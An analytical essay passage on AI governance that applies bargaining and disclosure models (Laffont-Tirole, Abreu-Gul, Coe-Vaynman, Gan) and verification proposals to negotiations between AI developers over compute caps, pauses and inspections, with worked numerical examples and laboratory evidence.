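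Laffont and Tirole study a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project twice. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only what the project cost. If efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme will get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that poses as very slightly less efficient loses almost nothing in the first period, because it was already making its best choice, and it gains a definite amount in the second. If the regulator pays efficient firms enough to stop this, less efficient firms imitate them, collect the first-period payment and leave before the second period.

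Laffont and Tirole also find that a regulator who is only slightly unsure about a firm should expect most types of firm to behave alike. A counterpart that already has a good outside estimate of a developer's compute may therefore learn little more from the developer's behaviour early in the talks.

Whether the ratchet works this strongly depends on the hidden fact staying the same. Laffont and Tirole find that full separation is still a bad policy for the regulator when efficiency changes slightly between periods. But in work they cite by Baron and Besanko, where efficiency is completely new each period and the regulator can commit itself, all the inefficiency occurs in the first period. AI capability is somewhere in between. (Experimenters have since looked for the ratchet effect in the laboratory.)

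### What a binding contract changes

The offer of 4.42 failed because the strong type would take the money for one round and then leave. A contract for all three rounds prevents this. Halting for three rounds costs the weak type 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the strong type 8.13. If the weak type refuses the contract and passes for strong, it can expect to be paid 5.70 in the next round for halting in the last two, which costs it 1.90. That profit of 3.80 is worth 3.42 today, so the weak type will sign for 2.71 + 3.42 = 6.13. The strong type won't, because halting would cost it more than that. The weak type demands the same reward for honesty as before, but the strong type can no longer collect it by halting for only one round.

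A counterpart does better still if it can commit to paying 1 a round and never more. Refusing can't improve the offer, so a weak developer signs at once (strictly, the offer must be slightly above 1). With a 25% chance that the developer is strong, this commitment is worth 0.75 × 3 × 2.71 = 6.1 to the counterpart. If the counterpart can still raise its offer after a refusal, it can get at most about 4.8, and a weak developer will sometimes bluff.

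However, the strong type never halts under this policy, although the counterpart would pay it between 3 and 4 a round to do so. Once the weak type has signed, both sides would like to abandon the announced policy. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, ask what a long-term contract is worth when the parties can't promise not to renegotiate it. (This is Oliver Hart, not Sergiu Hart, whose theorem covers non-zero-sum repeated games.) In lecture notes on the paper, Liang ranks the results for the side that makes the offers. Full commitment is best and a series of short contracts is worst. A long contract that the parties can renegotiate gives that side what it would get from selling a durable good, as in the Coase conjecture. So even a long-term contract that can be renegotiated removes the ratchet, though it doesn't restore the power to insist on a price.

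Laffont and Tirole assume short contracts partly because one government can't bind the next. Before revealing anything to a government, a developer has to consider what a later administration will do with the information, even if it trusts the officials it is negotiating with.

### Delay as a signal

In screening, the counterpart controls the pace, but in the model from *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), the parties choose it. As Ausubel and colleagues describe the model, a party that rejects an offer can commit to staying silent for as long as it likes. A strong developer can then show its strength by waiting longer than a weak one would.

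Suppose the cap is worth 3 to a weak developer and 1 to a strong one, and that two sides with no secrets would split the gain evenly. A developer known to be weak gives up 1.5 and keeps 1.5. One that has proved itself strong gives up only 0.5, so a weak developer passing for strong would keep 2.5. To remove the benefit of passing for strong, the wait has to reduce the value of that 2.5 to 1.5, a factor of 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.5 a year, that takes about nine months.

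The strong type then makes its own offer, and the counterpart believes it. Waiting reduces the strong type's gain from 0.5 to 0.3. Faster offers don't help here either, because a delay that didn't reduce that gain wouldn't convince the counterpart.

This applies only partly to AI talks. A developer can refuse to answer for nine months, but its model may no longer be ahead by then, and the counterpart will have learned only that the model used to be strong. Developers also stay silent for other reasons, such as a change of management or a dispute with regulators, and a weak developer can cite any of these to hide its weakness.

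### Holding out until someone gives in

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining in which each party privately knows whether it can give in at all. Suppose two developers are dividing a fixed allowance of chips, worth 1 in total, and each demands a share α, which is more than half. Each has a small chance z of being obstinate, meaning it will never accept less, perhaps because its government has forbidden it to. An ordinary developer can pretend to be obstinate. Whoever gives in first gets 1 − α, and the other gets α.

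Each side has to be willing both to give in and to wait. Let r be the yearly rate at which the developers discount the future, and λ the rate at which each gives in. Waiting for a short time dt costs a developer r(1 − α)dt in delay. With probability λdt the other side gives in during that time, and the developer gains α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The cost and the gain balance when

λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1)

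If r is 0.5 and both sides demand 60%, λ is 0.5 × 0.4/0.2 = 1 a year. When z is 5%, half of such talks end within about four months. If the other side is still holding out after a year, the chance that it is obstinate has risen from 5% to 14%, and after two years to 37%. Levin's notes on *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) give the time by which every ordinary developer has given in as −log(z)/λ, which is three years here. If both sides demand 75% instead, λ falls to 0.25 and the time rises to 12 years. Larger demands slow the talks because each side gets less by conceding, so it loses less by waiting to concede.

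If the two sides differ, the weaker one gives in immediately with some probability. If it doesn't, the contest goes on as before. A developer is weaker in this sense if it is more impatient, is less likely to be obstinate, or asks for more.

The order of offers hardly matters here, unlike in the screening models, as long as both sides can make offers often. Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare, if the parties can choose among a wide range of demands. The more patient side then gets the larger share. A developer that discounts at 5% a year gets three quarters of the surplus against one that discounts at 15%.

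Obstinate developers may be rare, but a strong developer that would rather race than accept the share on offer behaves like one, and a weak developer can imitate it for a while. In a related model by Chang, the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good or how attractive the buyer's outside option is, and this uncertainty alone can delay agreement.

### Learning from offers and from events

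Two AI developers keep racing while they negotiate, and the race itself produces evidence. Two models of wartime bargaining cover the same situation.

In Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), a state learns about its enemy from the offers the enemy refuses and from what happens on the battlefield. Powell considers secrets about the cost of fighting and about military strength. How long an army survives is some evidence of its strength but little evidence of how much its government minds the losses. Similarly, a run of strong releases by an AI developer is evidence of its capability, but doesn't show how much it would concede to get a cap.

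Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models a war in which both sides make offers while they fight. In Slantchev's equilibrium, the states learn more from offers and refusals than from battles, even though battle results are hard to fake and a state can choose its offers to mislead. They settle before either side has won, once they would learn too little from further fighting to justify the losses.

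Suppose a strong developer has a 60% chance of releasing a model that beats the market in any one quarter, and a weak one a 20% chance. A counterpart that begins with a 25% belief in strength moves to 50% after one such release:

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.5

A second good release raises the counterpart's estimate to 75%. Two good releases would therefore be enough in the example of the permanent halt, where the counterpart had to reach 60% before it could offer 60 without a loss.

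A developer can choose not to release a model, so a quarter without a release is poor evidence of weakness. A lost battle is better evidence in war, because an army can't easily choose to lose. Chip deliveries and electricity use are closer to battle results because they are harder to hide than a model.

### When the facts change or news arrives

Hidden facts also change during the talks. In Juan Ortner's *Bargaining with Evolving Private Information* (2023), a seller whose secret delivery cost keeps changing makes offers to a buyer who privately knows what the good is worth to it. Prices then fall gradually at first instead of dropping straight to the lowest level, and trade comes too late. Ortner's earlier *Durable Goods Monopoly with Stochastic Costs* (2017) helps explain how such a delay can last. A seller whose costs might fall has a good reason to wait before serving the customers who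 will pay least, so customers who would pay more believe that it will wait. Similarly, a counterpart that expects its new data centre to open soon can credibly refuse concessions until then.

In *Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons* (2012), Brendan Daley and Brett Green study a market in which buyers gradually receive outside news about an asset whose owner already knows its quality. For a time no one trades. Then either enough good news arrives to restore the buyers' confidence, or bad news leads some owners of poor assets to give up and sell at a low price.

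A strong developer has the same reason to wait. Suppose it can sign a deal worth 20 today, or one worth 30 after news has confirmed its strength. With a discount factor of 0.5 a year, it waits if it expects the news within seven months and signs today otherwise. Announcing that a public evaluation will take place in the spring can therefore stop autumn talks that would otherwise have reached a deal.

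In *Bargaining and News* (2020), Daley and Green find that a counterpart making frequent offers can't profit from adjusting them as it learns from the news. It ends up no better off than if it couldn't tailor its price to the different types. It even makes some offers that would lose it money if accepted, because it learns something from a refusal.

### Choosing when to show evidence

In all these models, a player's behaviour reveals its type. A developer with hard information can instead show it directly, but has to decide when. In the earlier example of Dye's model, a developer that could prove a capability of 0.45 disclosed it because silence was worth only 0.41.

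*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds public news that arrives later. The developer at 0.45 now has a reason to wait, because a rival's impressive launch may convince the counterpart that the whole industry is further along than it thought, which could raise the value of silence above 0.45. If the news is disappointing instead, the developer can still disclose its evidence. By waiting, it gives up only the difference between 0.45 and what silence is worth in the meantime.

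Bad public news sets off a cluster of disclosures, while good news slows them down. A developer may therefore learn more about its rivals in the week after a widely reported failure than in months of good results. This pattern holds only if developers could have disclosed before the news came.

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) considers a manager who may receive several pieces of evidence over time. Investors judge the same evidence more favourably if the manager discloses it later, even though the time the manager received it is unrelated to the firm's value. A developer with one excellent test result might therefore gain by delaying its disclosure. But the paper concerns firms that want to look good to investors. A developer that prefers to look weak, or whose results rivals would overtake within months, has different reasons for choosing when to disclose.

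The table compares the pace at which each model predicts that private information will come out.

| Model | Predicted pace | What speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Screening when the secret affects only the developer (Gul and colleagues) | Almost at once | More frequent offers |
| Screening when the secret affects both sides (Deneckere and Liang) | Bursts of agreement with long gaps between them | Evidence that raises the counterpart's belief in strength |
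| A new contract every round (Laffont and Tirole) | Little early on, more as the last round approaches | A long-term contract, or fewer rounds to come |
| Delay as a signal (Admati and Perry) | The weak type at once, the strong type after a long silence | Greater impatience, which makes a shorter silence convincing |
| Holding out (Abreu and Gul) | At a steady rate until a fixed date | More modest demands, greater impatience |
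| Offers and outside events together (Powell; Slantchev) | Gradual, usually ending before either side wins | Events that are informative and hard to fake |
| Changing costs and arriving news (Ortner; Daley and Green) | A pause while something better may still come | News that arrives soon |
| Timing of voluntary disclosure (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer; Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz) | Late, and in clusters | Bad public news |

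## How verification changes what is disclosed

Many bargaining delays last because the counterpart can't check what the developer tells it. Verification can supply the missing evidence, but inspectors may also see things the developer didn't want to show.

### What an audit does to a declaration

Suppose an agreement requires each developer to declare its chips, and an auditor then looks for undeclared ones. Compared with an honest declaration, hiding chips gains a developer 10 if the auditor misses them and costs it 30 if the auditor finds them. If the auditor finds hidden chips with probability p, hiding them is worth

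10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

which falls to zero when p is 1/4. Above that, honesty pays better. The auditor could therefore miss hidden chips nearly three times in four and still get honest declarations.

Below 1/4, the declaration is still cheap talk. Say that 40% of developers have chips worth hiding and the auditor finds such chips 20% of the time. All 40% will hide them, and a clean audit lowers the counterpart's suspicion only from 40% to about 35%. If the auditor improves slightly and finds hidden chips 26% of the time, nobody hides any, and the counterpart can believe every declaration. (In practice developers would differ in what they gain by hiding, so the change would be more gradual.)

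The chance of detection needed to deter a developer from hiding chips is the gain from hiding them divided by the sum of that gain and the loss if caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, it is 25%. Repeated talks add to the loss. If the agreement is worth 5 a round to the developer and ends when the auditor finds hidden chips, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 also risks future benefits worth 45, and the chance needed falls to 10/85, or about 12%. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is about 22%. Patience therefore makes honesty easier here, because a dishonest developer may lose the agreement, although it made honesty harder under the ratchet effect.

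An auditor can examine a sample instead of everything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in monitoring, suggest that testers examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. They would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. With the stakes in the audit example, this would deter anyone from tampering with 288 devices or more. But a thief may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out, and random sampling would almost never find it.

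An audit can also help a developer prove that it has *no more* than it admits, which a weak developer in the single-round model could not do. If developers benefit from looking weak, those with few chips will volunteer for audits, and the counterpart will suspect the rest of hiding chips. Unraveling can then start with the weakest developers.

A developer doesn't always gain from being able to prove its type. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties that would rather not be fully known, such as an agent whose employer would use the information to pay it the bare minimum. A weak developer facing the ratchet is in the same position. In some equilibria such a party does worse than if it had no evidence to show, and in others it does as well as if it had committed to the best disclosure policy. The effect of giving one side the means to prove its type is therefore hard to predict.

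### Why an honest developer may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to give inspectors enough access to show that they aren't arming, even though arms races are expensive. They argue that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help the other side win a war or an arms race.

In their model, one side can build a new weapon in secret. The other can monitor it, and can also start a conflict, meaning either a war or an arms race. In each round, let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals the building, λ the chance that building succeeds and k its cost. Let W be what a conflict is worth to the builder once it has the weapon, V what it gets if the deal collapses before then, and S what the two sides together gain by keeping the deal. With a discount factor of δ, the builder will not cheat if

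δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left-hand side is the largest reward the other party can offer for honesty, S, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right-hand side is what the builder expects to gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality the *transparency requirement*. The *security requirement* sets an upper limit on τ, beyond which monitoring reveals so much that the other party would rather start a conflict than keep the deal. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one.

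In an invented example, two developers divide a stake worth 10 a round, or 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A conflict now is worth 60 to the counterpart and 35 to the informed developer. Building secretly lowers the informed developer's payoff by 1 a round and succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds, a conflict is worth 80 to that developer. Without inspectors, the counterpart would detect nothing. The table shows what happens if inspections improve the counterpart's prospects in a conflict and worsen the informed developer's by the same amount.

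| Advantage the counterpart gains from each 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Most detection the developer can safely allow | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% | Possible |
| 0.2 | 67% | 81% | Possible |
| 0.3 | 69% | 54% | Impossible |

In the last row, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would give the counterpart an advantage of only about 2 out of a total of 100. Even this small advantage ruins the deal, because the two sides would together lose only 5 in a conflict and so have little to gain by avoiding one.

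Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and never requires perfect monitoring. They show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

Inspections could reveal a weakness in an AI developer's network that an attacker could use, or a training method that a rival could copy. Either would improve the rival's prospects if the deal broke down. How much inspections reveal depends partly on what inspectors have to look at. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which takes large plants and a long time, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which is quick, small in scale and possible at many military bases. The second ban requires much more intrusive inspections, at sites that hold many other secrets.

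### Iraq, battleships and missiles

The Iraqi government suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because inspections endangered Saddam Hussein himself. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

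American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding something, much as the counterpart in an unraveling model treats silence as bad news. They were right, but they misjudged what he was hiding. This account also conflicts with the idea that Iraq deliberately left others unsure about its weapons, as the small power does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence that Iraq used ambiguity to deter Iran, and plenty of evidence against it.

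Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Its guarantee to defend France would have been worth much less if the French had known how weak British forces were.

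During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to limit this way. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then decided it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor checked whether each missile that left was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

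This is fairly good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will see, but weaker evidence that this worry explains most failures of arms control. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the worry didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also rely largely on what officials said at the time to judge how serious the danger was. A government that wanted a treaty for other reasons might well have decided that its secrets were safe enough. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

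### How long a monitored pause can last

Inspections also have to work fast enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring two countries would need to pause frontier AI, and whether they would pay for it. It is a working paper by one economist, and its numbers are illustrative.

A leading AI developer and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, the follower has less to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, w.

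A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the country that advances gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6. Monitoring a country that cheats produces an average of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing is better for it than waiting.

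A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes notice and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic as in the audit example, deterrence needs a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. In terms of m, the condition is

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

With a window w of 12 months, the monitoring rate m must be at least ξ/w, or 0.032 findings a month. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. In general, a deal needs a monitoring rate between ξ/w and the gain from cooperation divided by the unit cost of monitoring.

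At the start of the pause, the countries can do more monitoring than they need. But they keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the less time it takes to catch up. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though its visible lead stays the same.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
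|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value in the last column drops below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain the pause until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, they can't start a pause. A two-month delay in restarting makes the pause end earlier, at month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the pause to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable.

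Even with this deterrence, a secret advance could succeed, because a country that cheated would escape detection 68% of the time. In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself, although with Gan's numbers the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, after the scheduled restart.

The result depends heavily on the risks that governments perceive. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 80%, while the payoffs above are based on 40%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance, so monitoring deters nobody at first. After six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to respond to be believable. The two countries can then sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

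### What hidden compute would do to the pause

In Gan's model, the countries know how much compute each other has. The paper doesn't cover what happens when one of them hides some, but we can draw an inference from its formulas.

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. To deter it from cheating, monitoring must find a secret advance at a rate of 0.383/4.4, or about 0.087 a month. The countries will agree to at most 0.056, so the deal fails. If the leader doesn't know about the extra compute and settles for a rate of 0.032, it has only a 13% chance of catching a secret advance in time. Before monitoring costs, cheating is then worth about 2.9 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for honesty.

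Suspicion of hidden compute could be enough to prevent a deal. With monitoring at 0.032, the leader nets 1.64 if the follower has no hidden compute, and about −0.21 if the follower has hidden compute and uses it. A race is worth 1.0 to the leader, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of hidden compute is below about 35%. A follower with little compute can save the deal by proving it, but one with a lot of hidden compute wants to appear to have little. Both will declare few chips, so the declaration is useful only if somebody can check it.

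A follower can limit how long a pause lasts without matching the leader's compute. In one of Gan's variants, the follower relies less on the leader's ideas and does as much research of its own as about 18% of the leader's compute would allow. The two countries can then sustain a pause for only two and a half months.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the information it reveals. Coe and Vaynman focus on the danger of exposure and consider the inspection budget trivial by comparison. Monitoring an agreement between AI developers would both use resources and reveal information. If exposure added a quarter to the cost of monitoring in Gan's example, the pause would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

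### Revealing secrets only to a party that has bound itself

One way to reduce the danger of exposure is to disclose only to a party that can't misuse the information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) work out what this could achieve, starting from an example of two countries on the verge of war. Some invented numbers make the example easier to follow.

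Two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. The second country wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak. The first country thinks the army is probably weak and offers 0.3, which is just enough for a weak opponent to accept. A strong one expects 0.6 from fighting and refuses. It could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, and would then get an offer of 0.6. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, and a surprise attack there would cost it 0.3, so it keeps them out and fights.

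Now suppose that each country can submit a binding commitment that depends on the other's. The second country commits to reveal everything if the first has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to exploit the weak point. The first country makes the matching commitment. A strong second country then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it expects from a war. If either submits anything else, the other tells it nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could get while being punished, including outcomes in which nothing is wasted on fighting.

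The requirements are severe. Each party has to read the other's commitment and be certain that it controls what the other does, without reading the other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine AI systems that negotiate by simulating each other. Each program discloses and cooperates if it finds that the other would do the same. To keep the simulations from going on forever, both programs occasionally cooperate without simulating the other. If they do so with a probability of 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The systems could also put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and the box erases its contents if one tries to send out a secret.

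No present institution or AI system can make commitments like these, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. Even if a company promises not to copy what its inspectors see, the inspectors will remember it. A more practical course is to have a third party inspect and report only whether the developer is complying. This would remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off if both sides trusted the third party. Iraq had reason not to, since the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The missile sensor at the factory gate avoided some of this difficulty because it could check only one thing.

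### What can be checked

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for similar ways to check narrow facts about AI computing while keeping models, data and code confidential. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier has to confirm that the developer described its declared computing accurately and that there was no undeclared computing. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

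| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The taps and the methods of analysis need more development |
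| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | A developer might invent records that pass the test |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
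| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

If three independent layers of verification each have a 10% chance of catching a violation, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will, which is just over the threshold in the audit example. Of the six layers, the three that rely on people would take developers relatively little preparation to use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the other three until engineers make substantial progress on them.

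Both sides also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the two could be wired together so that the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then exploit a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. The blocs would still have to agree on the enclosure that protects the mechanism.

A developer's claim about how many chips a declared building holds is the simplest to check. Inspectors can count the chips without seeing any code, though they learn where the chips are and how many a rival would have to match. Finding undeclared buildings is harder. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered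 site, as Aarne and Petrie propose, but this may miss smuggled chips.

Power use is a rougher measure that discloses little, because a meter shows roughly how hard a data centre is working but not what it is working on. To convert the reading into an amount of computing, inspectors need to know how much power a given job should take on a given cluster, and Baker and colleagues list working this out among the open problems. The type of job matters because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

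Training records show much more. A verifier can rerun a sample of the training and see whether it gets the same result. This requires the developer's code and data, so it would have to happen on a small cluster that both sides can guard. Researchers still need tests that can spot code and data designed to fool the verifier.

Some companies promised in 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators can check claims about what a company's models do, but they may also see more secrets than anyone else, and the company has to rely on their discretion. The arrangement could still be worthwhile for a developer that wants people to believe its test results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that announces one test in advance but can run others in private and report only the results it likes. If the audience is unsure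 enough how many tests the sender can run, and selective reporting would benefit the sender, the sender does worse than if it could truly commit to a single test. An evaluator who sees every test could remove the audience's doubt about whether results were left out.

Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would expose almost nothing, but the owners would lose all the income from running AI for customers.

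### Why compute is easier to check than capability

Training a model differs from running it much as producing fissile material differs from making a weapon from it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on big sites if they want to prevent a large training run, but they also have to worry about small ones if they want to prevent anyone from using an existing model.

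From a complete count of a developer's chips, inspectors can estimate the most training it could have done, which gives a rough upper limit on its capability. A weak developer needs such a limit to prove its weakness, and a test can't provide one because the developer could have a stronger model elsewhere.

This upper limit becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Even on the lowest of Barnett's estimates, a ceiling on training compute would have to fall by two thirds each year to keep a given capability out of reach. The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly and watch for any who disappear into secret programmes, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. These checks would become far less useful once AI systems could do the research.

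## Laboratory experiments and simulated negotiations

Models of bargaining and disclosure assume that both sides reason correctly. The counterpart takes silence as a sign that the developer's information is unfavorable, and the developer knows when to use an advantage and when to hold it back. In an experiment, researchers assign each player's private information, so they know what each player is hiding, which nobody outside a company knows about a real developer. They can therefore test whether people behave as the models assume.

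### What people make of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling with a simple game in which a sender has information and can disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. In theory, hardly any senders should stay silent. In the laboratory, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

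So the senders were taking advantage of the receivers' mistake. On the earlier capability scale from 0 to 1, suppose the counterpart treats every silent developer as a 0.4. Developers below 0.4 then stay silent. They average 0.2, so the counterpart overrates them by 0.2, and it will keep doing so if it never learns their actual capability. If it does learn this after each round, it lowers its estimate to 0.2. Now only developers below 0.2 stay silent, and they average 0.1. Each correction halves the estimate, and after four corrections only one developer in forty has any reason to stay silent. With enough feedback, a counterpart can reach the sceptical conclusion without working it out in advance.

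In talks between AI developers, feedback comes slowly. A counterpart finds out what a silent company had when the company releases the model, perhaps months later, and some models never come out. If it gets one such correction a year, four corrections take four years. (Less scepticism is reasonable if the developer may have no test results to show, as in Dye's model.)

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) report in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that many other experiments have found that unraveling stops early. One proposed explanation is that senders may not think enough steps ahead. On the scale from 0 to 1, a developer at 0.8 needs only one step of the unraveling argument to see that it should disclose, while a developer at 0.1 needs four. To test this explanation, Benndorf and colleagues compared a game in which senders decide simultaneously with one in which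 they essentially decide in sequence. Taking turns should make the reasoning easier, because a sender can react to what others do instead of predicting it.

It matters which side makes the mistake. I would not expect senders to reason shallowly for long in talks worth billions, because an AI company can hire people to think four steps ahead.

The counterpart's mistake is harder to fix by hiring clever people, because feedback corrected it in the laboratory. A counterpart could make up for some of the missing feedback by comparing what companies said in past cases with what they later turned out to have.

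### Using a secret or sitting on it

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had people play three zero-sum repeated games at the University of Strasbourg. Two are the coding and robotics games from the theory of repeated games, with different scores. In the first game, the informed player should hide which field it leads in until the last round, or very nearly so. In the second, it should reveal part of the truth by drawing lots, and in the third, it should use its information openly throughout.

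About 160 people took part, 66 of them in the hiding game. Each pair played 20 games of a single type, four at each length from one round to five, and the players kept the same partner and role throughout. After each game they learned the truth and their scores. The experimenters paid each player one euro per point of their average score in three randomly chosen games, so nobody could win more than ten euros. Some sessions also paid a fee for turning up. The table gives the results for the hiding game, which the control group played with neither side informed.

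| Rounds | Predicted score per round | Informed players' score | Same role in the control group | Chose their strong field in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 | 97% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 89% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 79% |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 | 73% |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 58% |

In games of two or more rounds, the last column should be at or near 50%, because a player who ignores the secret still picks the strong field half the time. The 89% in two-round games is consistent with 78% of players using their secret at once and the rest choosing at random. In five-round games, the same calculation puts the share using it at once at only 16%. Players therefore revealed their secret too early, but they held back more when they had more to lose. In five-round games, their use of the secret rose from round to round and reached 98% in the last one, when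 they no longer had a reason to hide it.

The informed players lost surprisingly few points through this mistake. A player who used the secret from the start against an alert opponent would average 1 point a round over five rounds, while the informed players averaged 2.65, partly because they adjusted to the length of the game and partly because their opponents were not fully alert. A perfectly informed opponent would have taken all 10 points available in a round, but opponents took 7.8 when the informed player had mostly chosen the strong field so far, and 4.0 when the informed player had mostly bluffed.

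Players had much less trouble revealing information than hiding it. They used it openly at least 94% of the time in the game where they should. In the game of partial revelation, in theory they should choose the strong field 75% of the time before the last round, and in games of three rounds or more they did so between 65% and 89% of the time. These averages don't show whether players drew lots once and stuck to the result or just changed fields now and then. Their opponents did worse. In the last round they should always have guarded the field that the earlier moves pointed to, but more than a third competed head-on instead.

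The published version of Jacquemet and Koessler's paper describes the match between the scores and the theory a little more cautiously than the working paper does, but it reports the same main pattern. The value of information was never negative, and it was lower in longer games.

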